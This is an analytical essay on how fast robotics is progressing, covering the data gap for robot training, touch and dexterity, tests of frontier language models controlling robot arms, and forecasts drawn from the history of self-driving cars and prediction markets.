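Skills that people use without thinking leave little written record. The internet contains millions of recipes, but almost nothing about how hard a cook grips an egg.

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-founded the package-sorting company Ambi Robotics, has estimated the gap between the data available to train robots and language models. In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) calculated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the data used to train a large vision-language model. Text alone gives a similar figure. A training set of 15 trillion tokens, or word fragments, contains about 11 trillion words, which would take roughly 90,000 years to read at 240 words a minute without a break. The largest set of robot recordings Goldberg knew of contained about one year of data, which many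 robots had gathered in less than a year. At that rate, matching the language data would take about 100,000 years.

According to The Robot Report, Goldberg was arguing against people such as Elon Musk and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who expect humanoids to do skilled work within a few years. His figure of 100,000 years measures the gap in data, but it isn't a sensible forecast because the rate of collection is rising. If that rate doubled every year, the total would reach 100,000 years of data in about 17 years, and if it grew tenfold every year, in about six. In November 2025 the robotics company Generalist said it had 270,000 hours of recordings, or about 31 years, and was adding 10,000 hours a week.

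Robots may also need less data than language models because they can start from models already trained on web data. Engineers have three sources of training data besides steering robots by hand.

Simulation is the cheapest source of training data for robots. Goldberg accepts that it works well for flying, walking and backflips, and the robots that sprinted in Beijing, which practised in simulation, support his view. He considers it unreliable for handling objects, because the result depends on friction and on tiny deformations where the gripper touches the object. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

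Video of people is plentiful. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but flat video doesn't record the exact motion of the fingers in three dimensions, and he doesn't expect an accurate way to recover it in the foreseeable future. Figure has trained a robot to navigate using only video filmed from people's point of view, but it built the robot's underlying movement control from other data, and a robot can navigate with errors of several centimetres.

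Working fleets produce the most relevant data. Ambi's machines gathered 22 years of it in four years while sorting more than 100 million packages. Each machine sorts about 520 packages an hour and drops a few of them. Waymo's 271 million driverless miles amount to about 1,500 years of driving, assuming an average speed of 20 miles per hour. Driving therefore has far more recorded experience than any household task, which may be one reason it is ahead. But a fleet mostly collects data on work it already does well enough for customers to pay for, and no comparable fleet is cooking or cleaning kitchens.

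Goldberg proposes building the first useful robots partly with conventional engineering, such as geometric motion planning, and letting them collect data as they work. He agrees with the optimists that learning from data will eventually prevail, but disagrees about when.

### Scaling laws for robots

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to past results, that links a model's performance to the amount of data or computing power used to train it. Language-model developers have used these formulas for years to decide how large a model to build. Researchers have made early measurements of scaling for robots, but there is no accepted standard.

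In 2024, a team at Tsinghua University collected more than 40,000 demonstrations and ran over 15,000 tests on real robots. Success in new places with new objects rose roughly as a power law in the number of different places and objects in the training data. Extra demonstrations in the same place soon stopped helping. With 32 environments, the robots reached about 90% success on two simple tasks. Generalist also reported a power law in 2025, but for how closely its models predicted recorded motions rather than how often they completed tasks.

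A power law can mean that reliability gets expensive. Suppose that

failure rate = c × D^(−0.3)

where D is the amount of varied data and c is a constant. Ten times as much data then halves the failure rate, and going from 10% failures to 1% takes about 2,150 times as much. The exponent of 0.3 is invented, and a small change in it matters enormously. At 0.5, the same improvement would take only 100 times as much data. Forecasts based on robot scaling laws will therefore be unreliable until researchers have measured the exponent on many tasks.

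Computing power seems to be a smaller obstacle than data. Epoch AI found that the largest models for handling objects typically used about 1% as much computing power in training as leading models in other fields. Robotics companies could train much larger models if they had enough data to make it worthwhile.

### Brooks on touch and hands

Rodney Brooks's September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, criticizes plans by Figure and Tesla to teach humanoids manual skills from video of people at work. Brooks thinks the companies are collecting the wrong data.

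Brooks argues that speech recognition, image labelling and language models succeeded by learning from enormous amounts of data that engineers had first put into a suitable form. Speech software, for example, cuts sound into short frames and splits them into frequency bands, a technique that grew out of telephone engineering. Over many decades, people had learned to record and transmit sound and images without losing the important information. Nobody has done this for touch, so he concludes that a robot trained on video never receives the information that dexterity depends on.

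Touch gives people detailed information about what they are handling. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. In an experiment at Umeå University in Sweden, a woman took seven seconds to pick a match from a box and light it. After an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long.

The experiment shows that touch matters a great deal for speed and for getting things right the first time. It is weaker evidence that dexterity is impossible without touch, because the participant did light the match. However, she could still feel forces in the rest of her hand and had learned the skill with her sense of touch intact.

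A 2026 experiment tests the value of touch more directly. Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, let GPT-6 Astra control a simulated robot on five tasks that involve contact, such as pushing in an HDMI plug. Each condition had 100 attempts:

| What Astra received | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Camera images | 14% |
| Touch data only | 16% |
| Camera images and pictures from the touch sensors | 30% |
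| Camera images and the measured forces in writing | 50% |
| All three | 48% |

These results support Brooks in two ways. Touch data more than tripled the success rate, and it helped the model much more as written forces than as raw sensor images, which fits his claim that the form of the data matters. But a crude readout of a few forces was enough for the gain, so robots may be able to do a good deal of contact work with far fewer than 17,000 receptors.

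Robots without touch sensing have had mixed results. Physical Intelligence's shirt-folding robot matched skilled operators, but this hardly counts against Brooks, who accepts that folding needs only a simple pinch and a precision of one to three centimetres. The Robot Olympics is a better test because Brooks used its challenges to illustrate how far robots had to go. Within months, Physical Intelligence's robots tried some of them and succeeded in about half their attempts. The robots used two-fingered grippers and had been trained on hundreds of demonstrations, so the result does not show that video can teach a human-like hand.

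Hands with jointed fingers remain difficult to control. Astra completed 76% of attempts on a set of simulated two-armed tasks with grippers but only 19% on a set for a humanoid with jointed fingers. The tasks differed, so the hands may not fully explain the gap. Models trained on recordings of that humanoid reached up to 60.5%, which suggests that training with a particular hand helps.

Brooks is probably right that video alone leaves out much of what delicate work requires. He also forecasts, in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, that robots in regular use will have "pathetic" dexterity compared with human hands beyond 2036. That could prove correct without holding robotics back much, because a robot with a good gripper and a force sensor does not need human dexterity to load a dishwasher.

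### Checking whether it worked

Language models improve partly by practising on problems whose answers a computer can check. For example, a model writes a program, automated tests run in seconds, and training strengthens whatever led to a pass. Practising with a robot on a real table is much slower, and someone has to judge each result and reset the scene.

*The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of the effort physical experiments take. Nine general-purpose language models controlled a pair of real robot arms on six tasks, in 1,800 trials across 15 configurations. At five minutes each, that is 150 hours of robot time, even if nothing breaks. Some trials ended early because Google's Gemini 4 Argon reasoned for so long that an arm overheated while holding itself up.

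According to Leet and colleagues, the tests on real arms in *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) were stopped after 33 recorded trials because Astra repeatedly commanded unsafe movements that damaged the hardware. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) could not run many trials with a real robot dog because they had to run them one after another. In one trial, the dog walked into a small bin, got its leg caught and dragged the bin for a couple of metres.

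A robot's sensors may not show whether it has succeeded. When a gripper in the Leet experiment pinched the thin wall of a bowl, its sensor gave the same reading as when it closed on nothing. The only reliable check was to try lifting the bowl. The stronger models did this consistently, while the weaker ones often let go of bowls they were already holding and tried again.

AI can take over some of the judging. Leet and colleagues used Astra to grade the trials from camera footage, though Astra was also one of the models being graded. Du, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRoboCritic*, required the model controlling the robot to state the purpose of each movement, so that a second model could judge whether the movement had achieved it. They compared the judgements with human labels for 400 movements. After training, an open model identified the type of failure correctly 74% of the time,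 up from 33%. Automated judging makes large experiments cheaper, but at this error rate it is much less reliable than a proof checker.

If checking is the main constraint, progress should be fastest wherever a computer can score the result, whether or not the task is physical. The evidence fits this well. Robots learned to sprint in simulators that score every stride, and success rates quadrupled in a year in the BEHAVIOR contest, where software checks every goal. Language models are weakest on work that only people can judge, such as designing evaluations. So part of the apparent gap between digital and physical tasks probably comes from differences in how easy the tasks are to check.

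### The cost of mistakes and the money spent

A robot arm, like a car, cannot always undo a mistake. When the stronger models in the Leet experiment scored badly, it was usually because they made an error they could not reverse, such as knocking objects off the table, bumping a safe shut before everything was inside, or squeezing a pen cap so that it shot out of reach.

A robot's mistakes are more serious when people are nearby. A humanoid needs powerful motors to be useful, and those motors make it dangerous when it loses its balance. Brooks would not go within three feet of one, according to the Deccan Herald. A company that has to keep people away from its robots will find it hard to test them in homes.

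Developers can also earn money sooner from products whose users tolerate mistakes. A chatbot that gets one answer in ten wrong can still attract millions of paying users, whose fees and feedback help to improve it. Waymo had to spend for over a decade before it earned much, because a driverless taxi that made a serious mistake on one ride in ten could not operate at all. If this is right, robots will improve faster once they are good enough to sell, and they will reach that point first in jobs where errors do little harm, such as sorting parcels.

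Investment also differs greatly. Fortune reported in December 2025 that investors were putting billions of dollars into humanoid robots. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent roughly $400 billion on capital projects that year, much of it on data centres for AI. The comparison is rough because those data centres have many uses, which could include training robot models.

More money could close much of the data gap. If an hour of robot recordings costs $50 for the operator and the machine, 100,000 years of them would cost about $44 billion, or a ninth of what those four companies spent in 2025. But that many recordings of a single task, such as folding towels, would be nearly useless, since the Tsinghua results suggest that variety matters most, and varied recordings cost more. Low investment also cannot be the whole explanation for slow progress, because it is partly a result of it. Investors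 fund what seems to work.

### Whether language models could speed up robotics

The explanations so far treat robotics as a separate field that has to gather its own experience. *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, 17 August 2026) argues that this separation could end suddenly.

Robot models have so far gained little from each new generation of language models. The vision-language model inside them is usually small. Physical Intelligence's first model, π0, used one with 3 billion parameters. But it already recognises a cup, so a better one doesn't make the grasp any better. The essay's author, who posted the full text under the name ameliakmichael, suggests that this could change once general-purpose models pass some threshold of ability, in one of two ways:

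- They could control robots themselves, either by commanding each movement or by directing a smaller, faster model that does.
- They could transform the training of robot models by building much more realistic simulations, extracting usable motions from existing video or inventing better methods.

Neither way would necessarily require large amounts of new robot data, so progress could be far faster than forecasts based on today's rate of data collection predict. The author also gives reasons for doubt. Robots may need more real experience, and coding agents had not yet sped up robotics dramatically. Ordinary robot models might become good enough before any of this happens.

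The first claim would gain support if a new general-purpose model sharply improved robot control on the same robot, through the same interface and without new robot data. Support for the second would require a robot that handled delicate objects in real homes after training mainly in an AI-built simulation. Customers paying for the results would be stronger evidence for either claim.

In July, Berman and colleagues found that language models directly commanding a simulated arm completed at most 5.5% of household-style tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 4 September, 18 days after the essay. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* tested Astra on RoboDojo's 42 simulated tasks. Astra succeeded in 22.5% of attempts, more than any of the 40 public robot models. The earlier GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.9%.

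Astra's lead depended on the kind of task. DM0.5 was the best of the specialised robot models:

| Kind of task | Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| New conditions | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Many steps | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% |

Without the open-ended instructions, DM0.5 would have led 23.7% to 20.4%. General knowledge evidently helps a robot work out what to do in a new situation, but robot training still helps more with exact movements. Results on memory tasks vary with the test. On another set of simulated tasks, *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) reports 92.1% for Astra and 60.8% for the best trained model on the leaderboard.

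Part of the jump since July could have come from better control software. Berman and colleagues raised one model's success on ten tasks from 6% to 32% just by giving it a pointer that reported the distance to objects. But in *VIA* (2026), three successive grades of OpenAI model succeeded 38%, 73% and 100% of the time with the same interface, so the model clearly matters too. *Embo-Harness* (2026) adds evidence that Astra was not mainly reusing robot motions from its training data. Astra did much worse when it had to command the joints directly, the form in which many robot recordings store movement.

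Performance on real robot arms is improving rapidly but is still far from dependable. Leet and colleagues gave partial credit for each stage of a task and found that the best score doubled about every 54 days between July and October. It reached 48%, so it can double only about once more on this test. Few trials ended with the whole task complete, because the models had only 40 movements per trial, and they do better with more time. Leet and colleagues report that in *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), Astra succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight set-ups on real arms, but needed tens of minutes and tens of dollars. Zhou and colleagues measured a success rate of only 40% on their own real-world tasks.

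Astra's mistakes are mostly physical. Du and colleagues found that only 0.2% of its failed movements contradicted its own stated choice of object or order. Far more often, it missed a grasp or aligned something badly. It also recovered well from mistakes, which robots trained on flawless demonstrations tend not to do. Half of its successful runs included at least one failed movement that it later corrected.

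Slowness is harder to overcome. Astra took an average of 28 minutes per attempt on RoboDojo, more than ten times as long as specialised models. As Epoch AI points out, a robot can work slowly if its owner is out. But Berman and colleagues calculated that balancing a legged robot takes about 83 commands a second, while the language models they tested could give only one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. Legged robots will therefore still need a separate fast controller for some time.

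A general-purpose model with no special robot training overtook specialised ones within weeks of its release, which supports the first of FAI's two routes. There is much less evidence for the second. Berman and colleagues tested language models that predate Astra, giving them four hours and a graphics processor to train controllers for simulated robots. The newer models did better than the older ones, but none got a humanoid to stand up from the floor.

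If language models become dependable at controlling robots directly, this approach could spread quickly. Isola (2026) points out in *Robot-Use Agents* that a model running in a data centre could operate any robot with an internet connection, without new sensors or processors on board. Robotics companies now have to adapt their software to each type of machine, which takes considerable work. Isola accepts that purpose-built systems still perform far better and warns that the internet connection could also let hackers in.

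## Arguments from self-driving and robot contests to AI forecasts

Nobody can yet measure how much language models will speed up robotics, so many forecasters argue by analogy. People who expect slow progress usually cite self-driving cars, while those who expect fast progress can cite the Beijing contests. Both arguments rest on assumptions that the people making them seldom state.

### The cautious argument from driving

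Spelled out, the argument from self-driving cars runs:

1. Impressive driving demonstrations came decades before wide service.
2. Rare situations that the cars could not handle caused the delay.
3. Other AI tasks have the same structure, with many easy cases and a few rare ones that matter most.
4. Therefore other kinds of AI will also take a long time to get from demonstration to wide use.

The delay between demonstration and deployment depends on which demonstration one counts from. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, an August 2026 essay, Brooks recalls a 1987 talk at which the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns showed a car driving itself on a freeway outside Munich. Waymo opened its driverless service to the general public in Phoenix 33 years later, in 2020. The delay is 13 years if counted from DARPA's Urban Challenge in 2007, and eight if counted from 2012,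 when Brooks rode along Highway 101 in one of Google's cars. An optimist would count from 2012, because the computers of 1987 were far too slow for city traffic. But people watching a new demonstration seldom know whether it is as far from deployment as the 1987 one was or as close as the 2012 one.

Rare situations explain only the last part of the delay. For the first twenty years, cars could not cope with even ordinary city traffic. There is good evidence that rare situations caused the later delay. In 2019, Cruise's chief executive, Dan Ammann, postponed its driverless service because the company needed many more "testing and validation miles", according to the market-research site Emerj. A company postpones for that reason when its cars handle common situations but it doesn't know how often they fail in rare ones. Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes in 2026 was also a problem with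 rare situations.

The claim that other tasks share this structure is the weakest. In *Self-driving car bets*, the AI alignment researcher Christiano (2023) points out that driving is unusual even for people. Most driving is easy, and the important thing is to avoid mistakes in the rare dangerous moments. Software engineers, by contrast, can test and reconsider their code before anyone uses it. Christiano therefore sees little reason to expect the need for reliability to delay automated programming as much as it delayed automated driving.

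A comment under his post adds that language models in data centres can increase their power use far more than a car's computer can, because the car runs on a battery. By the commenter's rough calculation, the computer that drives a Tesla uses 36 watts, or less than 1% of the battery over ten hours of driving. A computer using ten times as much power would reduce the car's range by about 6%, and one using a hundred times as much would take away most of it.

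Defenders of the cautious argument can reply that software agents also fail in rare cases, and that their reliability has lagged behind their capability. Christiano partly agrees. He thinks the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is larger than outsiders guess and will appear throughout machine learning. The gap should matter most where mistakes are expensive and hard to undo, as with an agent that can move a company's money.

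Even in those jobs, the delay could be shorter than it was for cars. Suppose a fault occurs once in a million uses, counting a mile of driving as one use. A hundred test cars that each drive 100 miles a day would have it about once every 100 days. A chatbot that answers 100 million requests a day would have it about 100 times a day. Developers would still have to notice the fault and fix it, but they wouldn't have to wait months for it to occur.

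### The fast argument from contests

The argument from contests has the same number of steps:

1. Contest records fell sharply in a year.
2. Those records track general physical skill.
3. The trend will last.
4. Therefore generally capable robots are near.

The robot record for the 100 metres fell from 21.50 to 8.64 seconds, faster than any human has run. But sprint times don't track general skill. At the same Games, nearly every relay team failed, and most teams let a person control the robot in the simulated jobs.

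The argument from robot contests is considerably stronger when it cites household contests instead of sprints, because chores are much closer to general skill than running is. Full-task success in the BEHAVIOR household contest rose from 12% to 48% in a year, although the contest is simulated.

Whether the trend lasts depends on which measure one extrapolates. Another improvement by the same factor would cut the 100-metre time to about 3.5 seconds, an average of 104 kilometres per hour, and one more would cut it to 1.4 seconds, which no legged robot will achieve. It makes more sense to extrapolate failure rates on chores, because they can keep halving for longer before reaching a physical limit.

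Self-driving cars also had a year of falling contest records, so they are a fair test of the argument for fast progress. In DARPA's desert races, the best distance rose roughly 18-fold in 19 months, from just over 7 miles to 132. Anyone extending that trend in October 2005 would have expected cars to go 30,000 miles between failures by late 2008. Roth put Waymo at about that level when it removed its safety drivers, and Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020, so the extrapolation would have been about 12 years too early.

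Robotics companies now have better simulators, language models to build on and far more computing power, so the wait after a contest may be shorter this time. This is a reasonable reply, but it makes the forecast depend on those tools, so the contest records add little.

### What car makers and technology firms promised

In 2016, MIT Technology Review's *2021 May Be the Year of the Fully Autonomous Car* remarked that people kept predicting self-driving cars were five years away. The deadlines for all the promises it listed have passed, as have those for others in Quartz's *The inevitable future of self-driving cars isn’t what you think* (2019) and Gizmodo Australia's *How are you enjoying your autonomous car?*. The table also includes a Ford press release (2016) and a General Motors plan reported by Fortune (2018).

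| Who, and when | Promise | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, 2012 | Self-driving cars available to everyone | 2017 | Trials only |
| Google, 2015 | A final product | 2020 | Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area |
| Wang Jin of Baidu, 2015 | Driverless cars on sale in China | 2020 | None on sale |
| Elon Musk of Tesla, 2016 | A hands-free drive from New York to Los Angeles | 2017 | Tesla did not make the trip |
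| Ford, 2016 | A high-volume Level 4 vehicle in a ride service | 2021 | No such service |
| John Zimmer of Lyft, 2016 | Most Lyft rides in autonomous cars | 2021 | Almost none |
| General Motors, 2018 | Its own self-driving ride service | 2019 | Postponed |

One financial analyst made a worse forecast than any of the companies. Vanian (2020), in *Self-driving car companies hit the pandemic speed bump*, recalls that in 2017 the analyst made a "conservative prediction" of 10 million self-driving cars on the road by 2020. By April 2019, Ford's chief executive, Jim Hackett, had admitted that the company overestimated how soon the cars would arrive. Cruise and Tesla moved their robotaxi deadlines from 2019 to 2020, according to *Driverless Cars Stall*, and then missed the new ones.

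Brooks keeps a list of 20 such predictions by executives. Eighteen had reached their target dates by the end of 2025, and he counts none of them as fulfilled. Of the predictions in the table, Google's 2015 promise of a final product came closest, if a taxi service in part of one metropolitan area counts as one.

These promises are poor evidence about forecasters in general, because executives were trying to attract investors and recruit engineers. Christiano remembers much more scepticism. In early 2016, he bet at even odds that people would be able to hail self-driving cars in ten US cities by July 2023. He made about a dozen similar bets, because nearly everyone he talked to disagreed with him. The three people he knew who worked on self-driving cars thought his 60% probability was crazy.

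He lost by only a few years. Waymo was in 14 US cities by the start of September 2026, so reaching ten took roughly ten and a half years instead of seven. When he conceded the bets in 2023, his new median for ten of the 50 largest US cities was two and a half years, or about the start of 2026, which was probably less than a year too early. He now thinks 30–40% would have been a sensible probability in 2016, and 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%.

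Executives' forecasts about language models have been more accurate than car makers' forecasts about self-driving. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of forecasting geopolitical events, had underestimated it most. AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, and the progress they expected in six months took six to 18 months. Eighteen months is a short test, and six-month forecasts are easier to get right than five-year ones. Still, anyone who had discounted AI executives' dates as heavily as the car makers' dates deserved would have badly underestimated progress.

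### Brooks's dated predictions

Rodney Brooks published forecasts in *My Dated Predictions* on 1 January 2018 and promised to score them every year until 2050 (Brooks, 2018). He started from the observation that people underestimate how long adoption takes after a proof of concept. Most of his forecasts are that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year.

In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, published in July 2026, Brooks (2026) declared one of his best-known predictions correct 18 months early. He had predicted that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. He expected Waymo to double from five cities to ten during 2026 and saw no way for it to reach 50 in 2027. He agreed to count cars with remote assistance as driverless, but not cars with a safety driver in a front seat.

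Waymo has since grown faster than Brooks expected, to about 15 cities by the end of October 2026. It opened in about nine cities in the first ten months of the year and would have to open in about 35 more in the next 14 months to reach 50, so his prediction looks very safe. Many of the 100 biggest cities are suburbs, though. The Phoenix area alone includes Mesa, Chandler and Scottsdale. Counting by municipality would therefore put Waymo closer to 50 than counting by metropolitan area, but Brooks clearly means metropolitan areas.

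His prediction about pick-up points is much harder to score. In 2018, he wrote that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off locations before 2032, even in a restricted area. In January 2025, he conceded that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like this", eight years early. But he did not mark the prediction wrong, because humans were in the loop, and he still listed it as open in July 2026.

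The verdict depends almost entirely on whether a car with remote assistance counts as driverless. If it does, Brooks was wrong by about eight years; otherwise, he may yet be right. He relaxed his definition for the 50 cities, where this didn't change the verdict, but kept the strict one for the pick-up points, where relaxing it would have made his prediction wrong. He is strict partly because Waymo relies on remote staff and pays gig workers about $20 for tasks like closing a door that a passenger left open. He also says the cars don't really stop wherever a passenger wants. In August, one dropped him away from his house even though he spent more than 20 minutes on the phone with customer support.

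Counting human interventions avoids disputes over definitions. In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, Brooks calls the intervention rate the key metric for self-driving cars because it will determine whether they make money. Waymo's intervention rate in California, measured by remote-assistance stops, did not improve between the second and third quarters of 2026.

A "no earlier than" prediction fails only if the event comes early, so a forecaster can be far too optimistic and still have every prediction count as correct. Brooks predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027, and he counts that as correct although their share in 2025 was under 8.5%. He says he was too optimistic overall. His record is therefore strong evidence against the executives' dates but much weaker evidence that his own dates are accurate.

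### Four time scales

Brooks thinks most bad forecasts come from confusing processes that run at very different speeds. The lengths below are his, and the last column applies them to driving:

| Process | Typical length | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Research, from new idea to solid laboratory demonstration | 10 to 20 years, sometimes much longer | Dickmanns's freeway car of 1987 to the Urban Challenge of 2007 |
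| Hype | A year or so from obscurity to advertisements on buses, in the case of AI agents | The promises of 2012 to 2018 |
| Deployment at scale | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware | Google's project of 2009 to a few thousand taxis in 2026 |
| Reshaping the economy | More than 50 years of use at scale | Hardly begun |

His software example is Unix, an operating system that Bell Labs began developing in 1969. Its free descendant Linux appeared in 1991, and every computer science student had heard of it by the mid-1990s, but Microsoft did not adopt it until 2012.

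One reader objected that the cycles are getting shorter, especially now that AI can help with the work, and suggested ten years instead of the 50 that the car took. Brooks answered that people in every earlier case had also believed that this time was different. His warning is fair, but it doesn't show that the reader is wrong. Brooks chose the examples, and some technologies have spread much faster. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of weekly users within three years of its release. Brooks also says he didn't foresee how quickly SpaceX would increase its Falcon 9 rocket launches, which grew by 38% a year for eight years.

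AI could plausibly shorten some of these processes much more than others. Research done on computers can speed up as soon as software does more of it, but deploying machines also requires factories, permits and customers. Denain and Rivière argue in *How fast could robot production scale up* that even if robots' abilities jumped overnight, production would take time to catch up.

Waymo's fleet grew from about 1,500 cars in spring 2025 to at least 3,600 in autumn 2026, or about 80% a year. At that rate, it would reach a million cars in nine or ten years. At Falcon 9's growth rate of 38% a year, it would take more than 17 years. A million cars each driving 170 miles a day would do about 2% of all US driving, so Brooks could be wrong by decades about research and still be roughly right about how long machines take to reshape an economy.

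### Forecasts for general-purpose robots

Forecasting platforms now have many questions about household robots, and the answers depend heavily on the small print. *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed*, a market on the platform Manifold, asks about the period before 1 January 2030. For a "yes", independent observers must document a robot that meets these conditions, among others:

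- It works in a variety of homes, including multi-level ones, and avoids furniture and pets.
- It does at least five complete chores from a list that covers cleaning, laundry, dishes, cooking, plants and pets.
- It fails at most 5% of the time, where a failure is an error that a person has to fix.
- It takes no more than five times as long as an average person.

The robot can cost any amount and need not be on general sale. The market's probability fell from 67% in January 2025 to 49% that December. Not everyone was persuaded by better videos. When Figure released a new humanoid, one trader objected that the company could have set up the tasks, trained the robot specifically for them and filmed several takes.

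The 5% limit is the most demanding condition. If a chore has ten equally hard steps, a robot can fail at only about 0.5% of them. By the same calculation, the winner of the 2026 BEHAVIOR contest failed at about 7% of steps, so that rate would have to halve nearly four times by the end of 2029. On the contest's older tasks, it roughly halved in the past year, from 19% to 9%. If that pace continues, simulated robots will meet the condition in 2030, slightly after the deadline. Real robots in unfamiliar homes would presumably need longer, unless progress speeds up.

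Forecasters on another platform, Metaculus (2024), expected a reliable and general household robot somewhat later. In October 2025, their median was August 2032, with a range from April 2029 to June 2038. Their forecast for a robot that can change a baby's diaper was July 2041. The nine-year gap illustrates that "general" in these questions excludes jobs where a mistake could hurt someone.

Forecasters give better odds to a cheaper robot that has to meet less demanding requirements. In July 2026, 112 forecasters on Metaculus put the probability at 74% that a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning new tasks from video would cost under $20,000 before 2030, up from between 42% and 45% the previous October. The reasons listed on the question page include falling Chinese prices and Physical Intelligence's π0.7 model. The page also lists uncertainty about the resolution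 criteria as a reason to expect a "yes". A robot could meet the criteria by learning a few simple tasks unreliably, so the 74% forecast is compatible with a much lower probability for the dependable household robot.

Robot sales depend on more than usefulness, since people also buy novelties. In October 2025, the median forecast was that Tesla's humanoid would become available to US consumers in May 2029, and forecasters on Metaculus (2024) gave Tesla an 18% chance of mass-producing humanoids by the end of 2027. On Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024), 23 forecasters expected about 3.5 million sales for domestic tasks before 2031. Brooks quotes the head of one humanoid company, who said its robots will be in 10% of US households by 2030. That would take about 13 million machines in the US alone.

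Brooks predicts that a robot able to get around almost any US home, with its steps and clutter, will be available no earlier than 2030 as an expensive product and no earlier than 2035 as an affordable one. In July 2026, he thought both dates might be too early because nobody had demonstrated such a robot even in a laboratory. He says the "homes" in humanoid videos are film sets with wide, clear walkways. If he is right, the Manifold market should resolve "no", because it requires a robot that can handle several floors.

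People who disagree sharply about AI in general disagree less about its reliability at everyday tasks. *AI 2027* is a 2025 scenario in which AI automates AI research within a few years and robots follow. Its writers and their critics together wrote *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025), which allows that rare errors could keep AI systems failing at routine real-world tasks until at least 2029, even if AI by then matters as much to the economy as the internet. Software could therefore automate AI research before robots can be trusted in kitchens.

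Questions about quantities are often easier to settle than questions about milestones, since people may never agree on whether a car is really driverless. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* describes a question about the percentage of US ride-hailing trips that autonomous vehicles will provide. An answer of 3% or 8% shows how far off a forecast was.

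### Whether people and organisations set the pace

Forecasts of AI capabilities don't establish how soon those capabilities will change society. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that how fast people and organizations change will limit the pace of societal change more than AI's capabilities will. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that the spread of AI in safety-critical fields lags decades behind its invention.

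Their main example of a bottleneck is medicine, where AI may find new drugs much faster, but clinical trials will still take years unless regulators and researchers find better ways to test drugs. They want to study and improve such bottlenecks, and they criticise people who want to preserve them for their own sake. They cite resistance to self-driving cars "despite their being safer than humans" as an example of that attitude.

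Self-driving only partly supports their argument. Waymo's cars have had around 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers since about 2023, yet they still do a tiny share of US driving. Much of the remaining work is buying cars, getting permits and preparing cities one at a time, which fits their argument. But regulators often acted because the technology had failed, as when California barred Waymo from its freeways, and rides did not surge when the state let the service expand. For most of the time since 2009, the delay was due to unreliable driving.

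Change could come faster through new companies, which don't have to wait for old ones to reorganise, and AI agents might take over much of the planning and paperwork. Waymo started its own taxi service, so it never had to persuade taxi firms to adopt its software. It still took 17 years to get from the start of Google's project to taxis in about 15 cities, with one of the world's richest companies paying for it.

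### Are slow robots evidence against fast digital progress?

Some people argue that AI can't be close to doing most office work if it still can't load a dishwasher. The strongest argument for this view comes from teleoperation. Remote operators use the same cameras and grippers as the software, usually without any sense of touch, yet most teams at the Beijing Games trusted operators more than software to do the simulated jobs. So hardware can't be the whole problem. The software lacks something that people have, perhaps the ability to work out quickly what to do in an unfamiliar situation. If so, the same weakness could limit AI on digital work that can't be checked automatically. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on such work and its performance on verifiable tasks.

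The opposing case is that robotics would probably advance slowly whether or not fast digital progress continued, because robots lack recorded experience and their experiments take so long. The likelihood ratio can then be close to 1. Suppose the current state of robotics would be 90% likely if digital progress were about to stall and 75% likely if it were going to stay fast. Someone who started with a 50% probability of continued fast progress should lower it only to about 45%. Direct evidence about digital work, such as the mathematical proofs of November 2026, deserves much more weight.

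Christiano raises a related objection in a comment on a forecast that assumes AI has already learned to learn as well as people do. Christiano objects to using self-driving cars as evidence of long delays after that point. The forecast itself gives several reasons why self-driving cars should not have worked yet, so their slow progress is unsurprising and is weak evidence about how AI with human-level learning would do.

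Which side is right depends on why robots fail. Their failures imply little about AI doing office work if they mostly come from missed grasps and misaligned parts, and much more if robots mostly don't understand what a new situation requires. GPT-6 Astra's mistakes favour the explanation that the problems are mostly physical, but this evidence comes from one model in a few, mostly simulated tests.

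Slow progress in robotics can also delay a forecast of general AI when the forecast's definition includes a physical task. Longterm Wiki reproduces the criteria of a Metaculus question about when general AI will arrive, and one of them requires a system that can assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari when connected to suitable robot hardware. One demonstration is enough, so the criterion tests capability, not reliability. But the question would stay open if an AI could do every office job and failed to assemble the model car. The forecast date therefore partly reflects expectations about robot dexterity, even when people quote it as a forecast for office work.
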